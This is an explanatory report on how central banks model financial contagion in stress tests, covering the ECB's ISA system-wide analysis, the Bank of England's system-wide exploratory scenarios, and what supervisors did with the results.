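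Budnik and colleagues treated non-banks in separate exercises because they thought how to model them together with banks was an open question. In one exercise, banks sold securities to restore their ratio of assets to capital, and investment funds sold securities to repay investors who were withdrawing their money. Banks sold far more than the funds, although the funds' share of sales had been growing.

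### What 18 banks expected to do

Budnik and colleagues also used a questionnaire that the authorities had been sending to large banks since 2014, about what the banks would do under stress if the EBA's rules did not apply. They compared the answers of the 18 banks that responded in 2018 with their model's predictions for those banks.

The banks agreed with the model about where they would cut. Both had lending to companies falling most, and foreign lending falling more than domestic lending. They disagreed sharply about money:

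| Source | Combined profit or loss of the 18 banks, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|
| The banks' own answers | Profit of about €25 billion |
| Fixed balance sheets | Loss of about €65 billion |
| The ECB model | Loss of more than €120 billion |

The banks also expected to raise new capital during the crisis, and the profitable ones planned to keep paying dividends. Each bank's plan might have been reasonable on its own, but no bank could fully account for all the others acting at the same time, and selling new shares is much less likely to work when 17 other banks are trying to do it too. The answers are therefore better evidence of what banks would try to do than of what they would achieve. The Bank of England later extended this approach by asking a wider range of firms how they would react.

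### The links in the 2025 system-wide analysis

Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, put banks and non-banks into a single model. They used a tool called Interconnected System-wide stress test Analytics, or ISA, with data for the end of 2024. The institutions in it own assets worth €92 trillion, and the sectors differ greatly in how much they stand to lose when markets fall:

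| Sector | How ISA represents it | Assets exposed to market prices | Share of the sector's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 96 banking groups | €4 trillion | 15% |
| Insurers | Totals for each country | €3 trillion | 36% |
| Investment funds | About 21,000 open-ended funds | €46 trillion | 81% |

An open-ended fund lets investors withdraw their money on request. The analysis concentrates on nearly 8,000 groups of such funds based in the EU.

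Losses can spread through several kinds of link. Banks lend to other financial institutions. Banks, insurers and investment funds all hold bonds and shares issued by the other two sectors. Insurers and other funds own large stakes in investment funds. Institutions with no direct dealings are still linked if they own the same securities, which is especially common within a sector.

The national totals for insurers can hide weak firms, as pooling did in Espinosa-Vega and Solé's study.

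### The order of events

The simulation starts with first-round losses.

1. Asset prices fall as they do in the market part of the EU-wide scenario, in which euro area share prices drop by 52%. Every institution revalues what it owns.
2. Banks add their other losses, mainly on loans. ISA covers a short period, so the team spread the first year's losses from the EU-wide test evenly over four quarters and used one quarter's worth.
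3. Investors withdraw money from funds that have performed badly. The team estimated the amounts from past behaviour.
4. Insurers recalculate what they owe. Their debts to policyholders lie far in the future, so the present value of these debts changes with interest rates, and some contracts make policyholders share the losses.

Second-round losses then build up in repeated rounds.

1. Institutions write off what they are owed by any that defaulted in the previous round.
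2. Those with spare cash lend to those that are short of it.
3. Institutions that are still short withdraw money from investment funds or sell securities in a fire sale.
4. The sales lower prices, by an amount that a separate statistical model predicts, and everyone who holds those securities loses.
5. ISA checks for new defaults. A bank defaults if its CET1 ratio drops below 4.5%. An institution can also default because its liquid assets do not cover the cash it expects to pay out.

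The rounds continue until the new losses are close to zero.

A loss can reach a bank without anyone failing to repay a loan. Suppose, for illustration, that a fund owns shares worth 100, an insurer owns 30% of the fund, and a bank owns some of the same shares, worth 10. Share prices fall by 20%, so the fund is worth 80, the insurer's stake 24 and the bank's shares 8. Other investors then withdraw 4 from the fund, which sells shares to pay them. If the sale lowers the price by another 2%, the insurer loses a further 0.48 and the bank 0.16, although neither sold anything. The smaller fund and lower price may lead more investors to withdraw, forcing the fund to sell more shares.

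One of ISA's assumptions about cash tends to overstate contagion, and another tends to understate it. ISA lets funds use only a limited part of their cash to repay investors, and doesn't let them suspend withdrawals or charge a fee for them. Real funds can often do both, which would reduce fire sales. ISA also assumes that institutions with spare cash lend it to those in need, which rules out the hoarding that concerned Haldane. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but don't discuss the second.

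### Where the 29 basis points came from

First-round losses lowered the banks' average CET1 ratio by 239 basis points. Second-round losses took off another 29, an addition of 12%.

Grassi and colleagues attribute the 29 basis points to fire sales and to falls in the value of fund shares. Most of the damage began with funds selling securities. Equities had fallen furthest in the scenario, so equity funds faced the most withdrawals and had to sell the most, which pushed equity prices down further. The article does not list defaults between banks, the subject of the original contagion modules, among the causes.

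The effects differed by sector:

- **Investment funds** had the largest losses in both rounds. Funds also own shares in other funds, so one fund's loss became another's.
- **Insurers** lost on their own securities and again on their stakes in funds. The fall in what they owed policyholders offset part of this.
- **Banks** lost less, because they own fewer traded assets relative to their size. The second round hit the largest global banks and universal banks hardest. Custodians and asset managers, which mostly look after clients' assets, lost least.

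In the 2019 fire-sale exercise, banks sold much more than funds did. Six years later, funds were the main sellers. Funds had grown in the meantime, but the models also made different assumptions about banks. In the 2019 model, banks sold securities whenever they lost capital, to restore their ratio of assets to capital, while banks in ISA sell only when they run short of cash. The finding that funds are the main source of fire sales therefore depends partly on how ISA models banks.

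The three ECB results are hard to compare for similar reasons:

| Scenario | Links between institutions | CET1 level at which a bank fails | Extra fall in the CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Simulated interbank loans | 6% | 6 basis points (median) |
| 2018 | Reported large exposures between banks | Full capital target, including buffers | 75 or 175 basis points |
| 2025 | Loans, securities and fund shares across three sectors | 4.5% | 29 basis points |

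Because the models changed so much, the steep rise and subsequent fall in the last column provide almost no evidence about the trend in contagion risk.

Uncertainty about the banks' hedges also matters more than the contagion result. A hedge is a position that gains value when the bank's other assets lose value. On average the banks reported hedges against about 20% of their market risk, and about a third had positions that would make their losses worse. The team adjusted the hedges in ISA until its first-round losses matched those in the EU-wide test. If the hedges covered 10 percentage points less of the risk, the average CET1 ratio would fall by another 40 basis points, more than the whole second-round effect. Grassi and colleagues warn that banks can change these positions quickly and that a hedge may work only for a short time.

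### Losses through clearing houses

ISA leaves out clearing houses (central counterparties). A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so each side depends on the clearing house rather than on the other. Euro area banks put 79% (by face value) of their derivatives and securities financing trades through clearing houses. If a member defaults and its collateral does not cover the loss, the clearing house first uses some of its own money and then a default fund to which all members have contributed, so the members share the loss. In 2018 the default of one small member of Nasdaq Clearing, the trader Einar Aas, used up two thirds of the default fund.

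In a box in the article by Grassi and colleagues, Antoine Baena and Philippe Molitor estimated what this sharing could cost banks. They started from a stress test of clearing houses by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, in which two members of each clearing house default. ESMA's scenario was much milder than the EBA's, with share prices falling by 15% rather than 52%, so they tripled the losses, to €13.7 billion. The clearing houses' own money covered €0.5 billion, and members paid the remaining €13.2 billion. This cost the banks in the EU-wide test an average of 9.7 basis points of CET1 capital, and all stayed solvent.

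This cost comes on top of the 29 basis points, but the two can't simply be added, because Baena and Molitor did not feed the losses back into ISA, where they might have caused further sales. Multiplying by three is also crude, because the default fund starts to lose money only once the failed member's collateral has gone, so its losses can grow faster than the shock. Baena and Molitor cite an ESMA sensitivity test to support the factor. They also note that their method leaves out urgent demands for cash, such as the extra collateral that clearing houses call for when prices swing.

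### Counterparties that fail together

The EU-wide test makes each bank assume that the three most vulnerable of its ten largest counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) will default. It treats these defaults as independent of one another. Baena and Grassi examined that assumption in a second box, using data from 15 major banks on their ten largest counterparties in each of ten sectors. The banks named 634 firms, of which 78% dealt with only one of the banks, but some dealt with as many as 11.

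Baena and Grassi ran 100,000 simulations of the value of each firm's assets over a year, using the correlations seen in market data from 2019 to 2024. A firm defaulted when its assets fell below a threshold set to match the probability of default that banks had reported. They added up the banks' losses in each simulation.

Allowing for correlation barely changed the average loss but made the bad outcomes much worse. To see why, suppose a bank would lose 10 for each of two firms that defaulted, and each firm has a 1% chance of defaulting. The expected loss is 0.2 whether or not the defaults are linked. But the probability of losing 20 rises from 0.01% if the defaults are independent to 1% if the firms always default together.

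In the simulations, correlation nearly doubled losses at the 95th percentile, the level that only one outcome in 20 exceeds. Losses were far higher in a version that used 2020 correlations and higher probabilities of default. In the worst 1% of outcomes in that version, more than a quarter of the banks lost over 200 basis points of CET1 capital. Because that version changed both inputs, the increase does not measure the effect of correlation alone.

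Investment funds accounted for 72% of losses in the worst tenth of outcomes, compared with 37% in the middle of the range. This was partly because funds were more likely than other counterparties to default, and to default together. The survey's design also contributed, because five of the ten sectors on the banks' forms were types of fund.

Baena and Grassi describe some of these linked defaults as cascades, but their method cannot show whether one firm's default caused another's. Two firms may fail together because one owed the other money, or because both owned the same falling shares. A bank that has lent to both loses the same amount either way, but the cause matters to a supervisor, because rescuing the first firm would save the second only if the unpaid debt was the reason it failed.

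### Keeping different kinds of link apart

The ECB's data has improved greatly since staff matched borrowers' names by hand. Euro area banks now report every loan of more than €25,000 that they make to a company or other legal entity. Other databases record the securities that each banking group owns and banks' repos, which are short-term loans secured with securities.

Aarab, Gottron and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network*, combined these sources for 114 large banking groups as of June 2021. They did not put everything into one exposure matrix. They built a separate network, or layer, for each kind of link:

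- loans with an original term of at least three months
- loans with a shorter term
- shares and bonds that one bank has issued and another holds
- repos and similar secured funding
- overlapping holdings of securities from outside the group of banks.

The last layer measures how badly one bank's fire sale could hurt another. If one bank owns five €100 shares in a company and another owns three, their holdings overlap by €300.

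The layers had very different structures. When the team added them together, the combined network mostly resembled the layer of banks' holdings in one another and hid the patterns in the loan markets. The combined figures were also harder to interpret, because adding the layers counts overlapping holdings twice.

The team applied DebtRank, the linear rule for distress contagion, to one layer at a time to see which banks mattered most. The most dangerous bank in long-term lending could cause distress equal to about 5% of that market. In the layer of shares and bonds, the highest figure was about 3%, for a different bank. Some banks could affect up to 10% of the repo market, though this estimate leaves out the collateral that protects repo lenders. A supervisor who ranks banks only on a single merged network could therefore overlook one that is central to a particular market.

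One of the team's own tests weakens the case against merging. They ran DebtRank on two layers combined and compared the scores with the sum of the scores from each layer. The two were close for most of the ten highest-ranked banks, so merging may do little harm to estimates of a bank's total impact. But it removes the information on where the impact would fall, which a supervisor needs to choose between, say, a limit on large loans and a requirement to hold more cash.

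Aarab and colleagues also simulated losses moving from layer to layer. A bank that loses money on long-term loans and falls below a capital ratio of 10% stops renewing its short-term loans to others. If that is not enough, it sells securities. They made each of the 114 groups fail in turn. Most failures caused no others, a few caused 10 to 15, and one caused 43. A bank's size did not reliably predict whether its failure would spread, since some large banks caused no further failures and some smaller ones did.

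These numbers depended heavily on how much cash banks needed to avoid distress. In the main version, a bank was in distress if its cash fell below 5% of its deposits and short-term borrowing. The team raised this to 10% for the ten most dangerous banks, and each failure caused about eight more defaults on average. At 20%, each of the ten brought down about 75 others. The loans and securities were the same in all three versions. Even with detailed data on exposures, the results still depended on one uncertain number, as they did with the loss given default in the basic module.

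### What reached policy

The ECB has for years used its models of first-round losses in the official process, where, according to Dees and colleagues, they support the EU-wide tests. The contagion results have had a smaller role, outside the official results. Staff called the 2016 calculation a "macroprudential extension" of the EU-wide test. The 2019 paper carries a notice that it does not represent the ECB's views, and the summary for policymakers, *A bird's-eye view of the resilience of the European banking system* (Budnik, 2019), emphasised the banks' resilience. In 2025 the ECB published the official results in August and the system-wide analysis in November. ISA started from the banks' official losses, and its results did not change them.

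Official bodies have used some of the tools elsewhere. European authorities ran ISA with a different scenario to study the risks from the EU's "Fit for 55" climate plan. The IMF drew on its work with CoMap in Austria for its advice on the Raiffeisen banks.

Banks have capital buffers to absorb losses. Grassi and colleagues argue from the 2025 results that something similar for non-banks, above all investment funds, would limit second-round losses. The ECB can't impose this itself, because it supervises banks, while other authorities supervise investment funds.

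## The Bank of England's system-wide exercise, which asked firms what they would do

The ECB's ISA tool assumes that institutions with spare cash lend it to those that run short. The Bank of England instead asked institutions what they would do. In June 2023 it launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), in which about 50 financial firms worked out how they would respond to the same market shock. In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) called the exercise the first of its kind in the world.

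The Bank wanted to fill a gap between two existing methods. Central banks' system-wide models do not capture complicated behaviour under stress well, which has limited the models' influence on policy. Ordinary stress tests involve the firms but typically cover a single sector, so they miss how sectors react to each other.

### Two crises that ran through non-banks

Two recent crises had made this gap more worrying. Both spread largely through demands for margin, the cash or securities a firm hands over to guarantee its side of a trade. Variation margin covers losses already caused by price moves, while initial margin covers further losses that could arise while a clearing house closes out a failed member's trades.

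In March 2020, as Covid spread, investors around the world rushed to turn their assets into cash, an episode known as the "dash for cash". According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), UK clearing houses raised their initial margin requirements by about 31%, to £58 billion, and daily variation margin calls averaged five times their level in January and February. Investors also withdrew about 11% of the money in money market funds, which companies and other funds use much like bank accounts.

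The second crisis began in the UK in September 2022. Pension schemes owe more in present-value terms when interest rates fall. Many protect themselves against this with liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy UK government bonds, called gilts, partly with borrowed money. When gilt prices fell sharply that month, the funds had to post more margin. They sold gilts to raise it, which lowered prices further and led to new margin calls. LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, and the Bank of England had to intervene. Supervisors would have had no warning of either crisis from an exposure matrix of loans between banks.

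### The shock and the first round

The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and more than 90% of the market for LDI funds that borrow. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

The Bank first collected data on what the firms owned and how sensitive they were to market movements, and used it to design the scenario. In it, geopolitical tensions cause a market shock that lasts ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra interest that companies with good credit ratings pay to borrow in sterling rises by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund outside the exercise also defaults, so every lender has reason to worry about its clients.

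In November 2023 the Bank sent the firms a day-by-day account of events, with paths for about 40 market prices and indicators. Each firm started from its real balance sheet on 31 October. Non-banks calculated each day's effect on their business and explained what they would do and why. Banks reported which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. Every firm estimated the margin it would pay to or receive from the other participants.

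The Bank then added up the answers and scaled them to represent the whole market, including firms that had not taken part. It estimated that non-banks would need about £101 billion at short notice:

| Why non-banks needed money | £ billion | How they met the need | £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation margin | 86 | Pledging securities | 80 |
| Initial margin | 8 | Withdrawing from money market funds | 9 |
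| Withdrawals by their investors | 7 | Borrowing against securities | 6 |
| | | Using cash | 3 |
| | | Other actions | 3 |

Non-banks met this first demand fairly easily because they could pledge securities instead of selling them. Their later actions caused more of the trouble. Since 2022, regulators had expected LDI funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the rise in the scenario. The funds used part of this buffer and then, while the crisis was still going on, asked their pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill it. Most schemes would have raised the money by selling assets, often from a list agreed in advance and regardless of price. An LDI fund's losses could therefore affect other markets without the fund coming close to failing.

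### Funding that banks would not have provided

The Bank could compare the two sides of many transactions because both the borrower and the lender had answered. The most serious conflict between their answers was over repos, which are short-term secured loans.

More than half of the participating fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have provided the extra repo. Banks were willing to renew existing repos for almost all their clients in the exercise, but would have increased lending to fewer than 20% of them.

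The banks had enough money to lend more. They borrowed £20 billion from the Bank of England during the scenario, and their own balance sheets were not under severe strain. They held back because they were unsure which clients might default. Many also protected themselves by raising the haircut on the repos they did renew, often doubling it within days. The haircut is the gap between a bond's value and the amount a bank lends against it. If it rises from 2% to 4%, a fund that has borrowed £98 against £100 of gilts can borrow only £96 on renewal and has to find the other £2.

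In this scenario the conflict did little damage, because non-banks wanted only modest amounts of extra repo and most could fall back on cash or money market funds. A harsher shock could have made it more damaging. The Bank asked the lenders what they would do if they had to cut their gilt repo lending to clients by 15%. Their answers implied that hedge funds would lose about 30% of their gilt repo borrowing, and some hedge funds and LDI funds said they would then sell gilts.

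Firms also misjudged initial margin, this time by expecting too large an increase. The typical bank that traded through a clearing house expected a rise nine times as large as the clearing house did. Banks had assumed that margin would jump as it had in earlier crises. But the clearing houses' models already included data from those crises, so margin requirements were high before the shock and rose by less than 5%. After several calm years, firms that rely on recent experience in the same way could expect too small an increase.

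Expectations matched where firms were following clear rules, such as the formula for variation margin or a contract between a pension scheme and its LDI manager, but clashed where the outcome depended on someone's discretion.

The repo finding is the best argument for asking firms directly. A model can include banks that refuse to lend, but its designer has to decide in advance that they will. Unless the designer also models what borrowers expect, the results cannot show that borrowers are relying on loans that banks plan to refuse.

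### The second round, and the markets under pressure

In the second round, completed in 2024, the Bank and other regulators met the firms and warned them that, given their combined answers, extra repo might not be available and sales of corporate bonds could overwhelm the market. The Bank then made the scenario worse to reflect the first-round answers, with lower corporate bond prices, tighter repo lending and fewer derivatives available for hedging. It asked the firms what they would change.

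Most sellers of corporate bonds changed their plans very little. Pension schemes were following lists they had agreed in advance, and insurers wanted to sell bonds they expected rating agencies to downgrade. Sell orders totalled roughly £7.5 billion, in a market where about £1 billion is traded on a typical day. Banks had been willing to buy and temporarily hold about £4 billion, and slightly less after the second round.

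Lower prices led some insurers and pension schemes to buy, and the value of bonds without a buyer fell from about £3 billion to £2 billion. Other investors said they would need weeks or months before buying, partly to study the companies that issued the bonds. The Bank called the result a "jump to illiquidity", meaning that the market would suddenly stop working as a place to raise cash. It found no sign of a spiral like the one in 2022, when falling prices forced more and more sales.

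The two rounds resemble the repeated rounds of a contagion module, but a model can keep running until nothing changes. The exercise stopped while £2 billion of bonds still had no buyer, so it showed that prices would have to fall further but not how far.

The gilt market held up much better. Non-banks sold only about £4.7 billion of gilts. Hedge funds bought £0.9 billion, and banks bought £2.2 billion for their own trading and hedging. Banks also took most of the rest as market makers, which buy from clients and hold the bonds until another buyer appears. Sales were low partly because LDI funds had become smaller and safer. The pension liabilities they hedged had fallen from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to £600 billion two years later.

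The margin of safety was thin, however. The sales used up 70% of what market makers were willing to hold before demanding a better price, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. If hedging had become very difficult, the same sales would have exceeded the market makers' limit by 30%.

The result also went out of date quickly. In October 2023 hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but a year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that the same shock, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could now lead them to sell up to £5 billion more gilts. This would more than double total sales and exhaust the market makers' capacity.

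### What policy followed

The Bank set no pass mark for individual firms and focused its conclusions on markets and rules. The most direct response to the repo problem is a new facility that lets the Bank lend cash to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds against gilts if the gilt market breaks down, bypassing banks that will not lend. The facility opened for applications in January 2025. The Bank was already developing it when it published the results, so the exercise did more to strengthen the case for the facility than to prompt it.

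Changes to the repo market itself have been slower. The Bank of England published a discussion paper in 2025 and a response to comments in 2026, and in July 2026 it was still weighing the costs and benefits of reforms such as sending more repos through clearing houses, which would make banks less worried about a client defaulting.

The corporate bond finding led the pensions regulator to plan better data on which assets schemes intend to sell in a crisis, so that schemes could see when many of them were relying on the same buyers. The Bank concluded that the 2023 guidance on buffers for LDI funds had worked and should stay in place. In June 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates money market funds, announced that it would expect them to hold larger buffers of liquid assets. It had first consulted on the reforms in December 2023, a year before the exercise's final report.

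### A model of the same interactions

Three years before the exercise began, Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis, Nahai-Williamson and Wetzer (2020) published a simulation of similar interactions in *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions*, a Bank of England working paper. They describe a financial system by its institutions, the contracts between them, the markets they trade in, the constraints they face and how they behave. A constraint might be a minimum capital ratio, and the behaviour is a rule for what a bank does when it nears that minimum. They then built a stress test of the European financial system in which several kinds of contagion operate together.

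Their main result on buffers is that resilience depends heavily on whether banks are willing to use them. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10. Its legal minimum is 6% of assets, so the remaining 4 is a buffer. It loses 3, which leaves assets of 97 and capital of 7, or 7.2%. If it is willing to use the buffer, it doesn't have to sell anything. If it insists on returning to 10%, it has to shrink its assets to 70 with a fire sale of 27, and the buffer does not protect the system.

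Farmer and colleagues also found that authorities who set buffers without a system-wide model could severely underestimate how large the buffers need to be. The same results in an ordinary stress test could come from a stable or an unstable system, depending on how strongly the system amplified shocks.

The Bank's exercise provides some evidence for the first result, though it concerned non-banks' collateral and cash more than banks' capital. The LDI funds used their buffers as intended, so a regulator who looked only at those funds would have seen a success. But the funds wanted to refill their buffers within days, which was one of the main reasons for the corporate bond sales.

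Farmer and colleagues could easily rerun their model with larger buffers or different rules, but they had to choose the rules themselves. The Bank learned the rules from the firms, but needed well over a year to run one scenario. It has since said that it will build its own system-wide simulations based on what firms told it, which would combine the two methods.

### Whether to believe the firms

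A firm may not want to tell its supervisor that it would abandon clients or dump its bonds. Even an honest answer may be wrong, because the people filling in the forms have time to think and are not losing money. Banks' answers to the ECB's 2018 questionnaire were far more optimistic than the results of the ECB's model.

The Bank accepted that the results were what firms said they would do, not a forecast. It checked the answers against its own model, the answers of the firms on the other side of each transaction, and what firms had done in earlier crises. Staff questioned firms about discrepancies and made a limited number of corrections. Firms also had less reason to make themselves look good than in an ordinary stress test, because the Bank was not judging their individual resilience.

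These checks are most convincing for the repo finding. Banks had little to gain by telling their supervisor that they would turn clients away, and their answers contradicted the claim that did sound too optimistic, which was that funds could borrow more.

The checks were much weaker for banks' answers about how many bonds they would buy, because no other firm could confirm them. The reassuring result for gilts depends on these answers. If market makers had been willing to buy 30% fewer gilts than they reported, the sales in the scenario would have reached their limit. The Bank acknowledged that in a real crisis, bank managers might be more cautious than their answers suggested.

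Firms may also have underestimated operational problems. Most expected no material losses from failures of computer systems or suppliers, and few estimated the cost. Yet operational problems were a major feature of the 2022 crisis, when pension schemes struggled to get money to their LDI funds in time. Schemes have since improved their procedures for moving money, but have not had to use them in a crisis as severe.

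The conflict that broke out in the Middle East in 2026 provided a partial test. Hedge funds then sold about twice as many gilts as insurers and pension funds had sold before the Bank intervened in 2022. The gilt market kept working, partly because the sales were spread over a month instead of a week and other investors were willing to buy. Repo lending also held up, but cash was plentiful and the strain was mild. Non-banks faced about £0.4 billion of variation margin calls on interest rate derivatives in the first days of the conflict, compared with about £13 billion in the 2022 crisis. The episode therefore shows little about whether banks would refuse to lend in a severe shock.

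### The second exercise, on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank launched a second exercise, on private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to them directly. These funds have become an important source of money for UK businesses, but they publish little information and have never been through a severe downturn at their current size. The 46 participants include banks, institutional investors and 17 managers of private funds, who have provided about half of private credit to UK companies in recent years.

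The Bank's first findings, published in July 2026, describe the market before any shock. The managers reported investments in more than 520 UK companies with combined revenue of over £230 billion. The typical company had net debt of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which left it limited room to absorb lower profits or higher interest rates.

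Investors are less likely to rush to withdraw here than in the markets of the first exercise. In the sample, 96% of the UK private equity is in funds that investors cannot leave early, although just under a quarter of the private credit is in funds that allow periodic withdrawals. Pressure could build more slowly as companies try to refinance their loans. Only about 5% of the private credit debt falls due by the end of 2027, but half of the loans do by 2030.

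The new scenario therefore lasts five years instead of ten days. It begins with geopolitical events that disrupt supply chains. Share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Firms received the scenario in June 2026, and the first round was in its final stages by late October. The governor expected to publish the first-round results during 2026 and a final report in early 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*.

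The Bank may turn to AI after that. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), cited an unnamed source who said turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next system-wide exercise. Another source said the Bank had not decided anything. Officials worry, among other things, that AI agents used in trading could respond to a shock in similar ways and so make it worse.

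## What supervisors learned from the modules and what they did with them

The table compares one application of each of the five tools.

| Tool and date | Institutions | Source of the links | What starts contagion | Second-round losses | Decision the result informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMSI, 2011 | Five UK banks | Reported large exposures, with gaps estimated | A bank crosses a threshold for capital or danger zone points | None | None reported |
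| IMF simulation for Austria, 2020 | Seven large banks, failing in turn, in a system of almost 600 | Credit register, loans above €350,000 | The assumed failure of one bank | 1.2% to 41% of the system's capital in the worst case | Advice on the Raiffeisen sector |
| Bank of England solvency contagion model, 2016–17 | Seven UK lenders | Reported exposures among the seven | Any fall in a bank's capital | Negligible, no figure published | None reported |
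| ECB's ISA, 2025 | 96 banking groups, insurers by country, about 21,000 funds | Reported loans, securities and fund shares | Withdrawals, cash shortages and defaults | 29 basis points of CET1 | An argument for buffers at non-banks |
| Bank of England system-wide exercise, 2023–24 | About 50 firms of many kinds | The firms' own answers | Margin calls, withdrawals and lenders' caution | Not measured as capital; £2 billion of bonds without a buyer | Support for a new lending facility and for better pension data |

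The figures in the losses column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The Austrian range is for losses after a large bank has already failed, the ECB figure is for losses that start with falling markets, and the Bank of England's figures are for sales and unsold bonds.

All the models depend heavily on a few numbers that somebody had to choose. The system-wide exercise depended instead on the firms' own answers.

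The size of the measured losses had little to do with a result's influence. The most specific responses followed the Austrian simulation, which pointed to one banking group's central institution, and the system-wide exercise, which pointed to a repo market where many funds expected loans that banks did not plan to make. A supervisor can act on either of those findings, but it is much less clear how to act on a loss of 29 basis points spread across 96 banking groups. None of the five cases includes a record of a supervisor raising a bank's capital requirement because of a contagion result.

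### Evidence from reviewers and users

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives the broadest picture of practice in *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017), a survey of 31 authorities in 23 countries. Authorities used their stress test results mainly to check banks' own assessments of how much capital and cash they needed. Those that looked at feedback effects mostly did so top-down, and fewer than half of all authorities gave banks any guidance on modelling them. Fewer than one in five said supervisors commonly shared stress test plans and results with their foreign counterparts, so an authority could easily lose track of losses once they crossed a border.

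*Making supervisory stress tests more macroprudential*, a 2015 Basel Committee working paper, describes network analysis as useful for broadening the tests. Bakoush, Gerding and colleagues report that the IMF's 2014 review of its country assessments called for deeper analysis of interconnectedness.

An outside expert who examined the Bank of England's tests for the IMF, however, gave contagion the lowest priority. The IMF's *The Bank of England's Stress Testing Framework* (2016) sorts the Bank's models into three kinds: models of individual loan books, models of whole products or sectors, and "system" models of how trouble spreads. It describes the system models as a research programme. Its main example, RAMSI, was still "under development" five years after the Bank had used it in the IMF's 2011 assessment. The note urges the Bank to speed up its investment in models, especially the first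 two kinds, which the Bank could use both to check the banks' figures and to try out scenarios quickly. This order also makes sense for modelling contagion, because a contagion module starts from the first-round losses and carries over any error in them.

The most detailed evaluation is *Evaluation of the Bank of England's approach to concurrent stress testing* (Bank of England, 2019), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the chair of the Bank's board. The office interviewed policymakers, all seven participating lenders and outside experts. It concluded that the tests had achieved their main aim of giving the policy committees an orderly way to judge how much capital banks needed. The tests also took a lot of work. They occupied the equivalent of 50 to 60 full-time staff at the Bank, and each year the seven lenders supplied 9 to 10 million data points and answered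 about 300 further questions.

The office found much less to report about contagion. It noted that the Bank had built models of how shocks could grow as they spread through the system, but its example of a useful model was one of mortgage losses. It also said the Bank had tended to track progress on modelling by the resources committed, and recommended judging each model by how much it had helped staff and policymakers reach a judgement. By that standard, a contagion model whose estimated effect is negligible every year can still be useful, but only if someone would have decided differently without it.

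The evaluation also identified a limit that better modelling would not remove, because it comes from the rules of the test. In past crises, banks cut their lending, which hurt households and businesses and led to further losses for the banks. The test deliberately excludes this loop. The Bank wants to know whether banks have enough capital to keep lending in a crisis, so it does not let them pass by cutting their lending beyond a certain point.

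In its reply, the Bank of England (2019) made feedback between institutions one of two priorities for its models, and said the models should cover the whole financial system, not only the tested banks. It asked for outside views again while preparing its 2024 framework. Some banks questioned whether they needed a full test every year. Academics said the Bank should now use stress tests more to find tipping points, including those that arise from fire sales, contagion and the interaction between a bank's solvency and its access to cash. They also wanted the Bank to say more about the limits of its models outside historical experience. The Bank made the full test less frequent and contagion analysis optional.

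In a January 2025 speech, a Bank of England official described tests that capture feedback between sectors as an aspiration, although the Bank had announced much the same plan in 2015.

### The US Federal Reserve

The Independent Evaluation Office also compared the Bank's approach with those of other authorities. In the main US test, the Federal Reserve ran banks' data through its own models and judged each bank's capital individually. In 2019 its work on how shocks grow as they spread was still at the research stage. The Bank of Japan already included some feedback between banks and the wider economy.

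The office attributed such differences to the authorities' aims. The Federal Reserve mainly wanted to know whether each bank had enough capital, while the Bank of Japan was looking for risks to the whole system. The US tests probably also leave out contagion for a practical reason, which is that their results help determine each bank's capital requirement. If they included contagion, a bank's requirement could rise because of weaknesses at other banks, which it can neither see nor correct. Supervisors avoid this problem by instead imposing a surcharge on the bank whose failure would do the damage.

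The Federal Reserve does assume some failures in its tests. Banks with large trading or custody businesses have to allow for the default of their largest counterparty. In separate exploratory exercises in 2024 and 2025, which did not affect capital requirements, the Federal Reserve estimated how much the biggest banks would lose if five large hedge funds failed. These are all first-round losses, and no bank in the tests fails because another tested bank has failed.

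### Why stress tests gave no warning before 2008

In August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) begins with this example. The three economists, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, knew of no system-wide stress test that had identified the growing dangers before the crisis. They argue that stress tests are badly suited to giving early warnings in calm times.

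Most stress test models treated the effect of a shock as roughly proportional to its size and included little or no feedback, so they produced heavy losses only if the scenario was extreme. Real financial crises happen because the system has become so fragile that a shock of ordinary size can break it. Borio and colleagues point to data on 43 banking crises in 30 countries. On average, when the crisis began, the economy had not yet shrunk much, property prices had not fallen far and credit was still growing. The typical stress test assumes the opposite order, with a deep recession first and bank losses after it.

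*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with what happened in a large number of past crises. The great majority of scenarios based on historical data were not severe enough unless the economy was already weak.

The other reason is when authorities run the tests. Borio and colleagues describe a "paradox of financial instability", in which the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. Late in a boom, profits are high, few borrowers default and markets are calm, and the tests take these conditions as data. Few people will take a severe scenario seriously at that point either. Before the crisis, the gap between the rate at which banks lent to one another and a nearly risk-free rate was usually 10 to 15 basis points. A test that assumed a gap of 300 would have seemed absurd, but the gap rose above that during the crisis.

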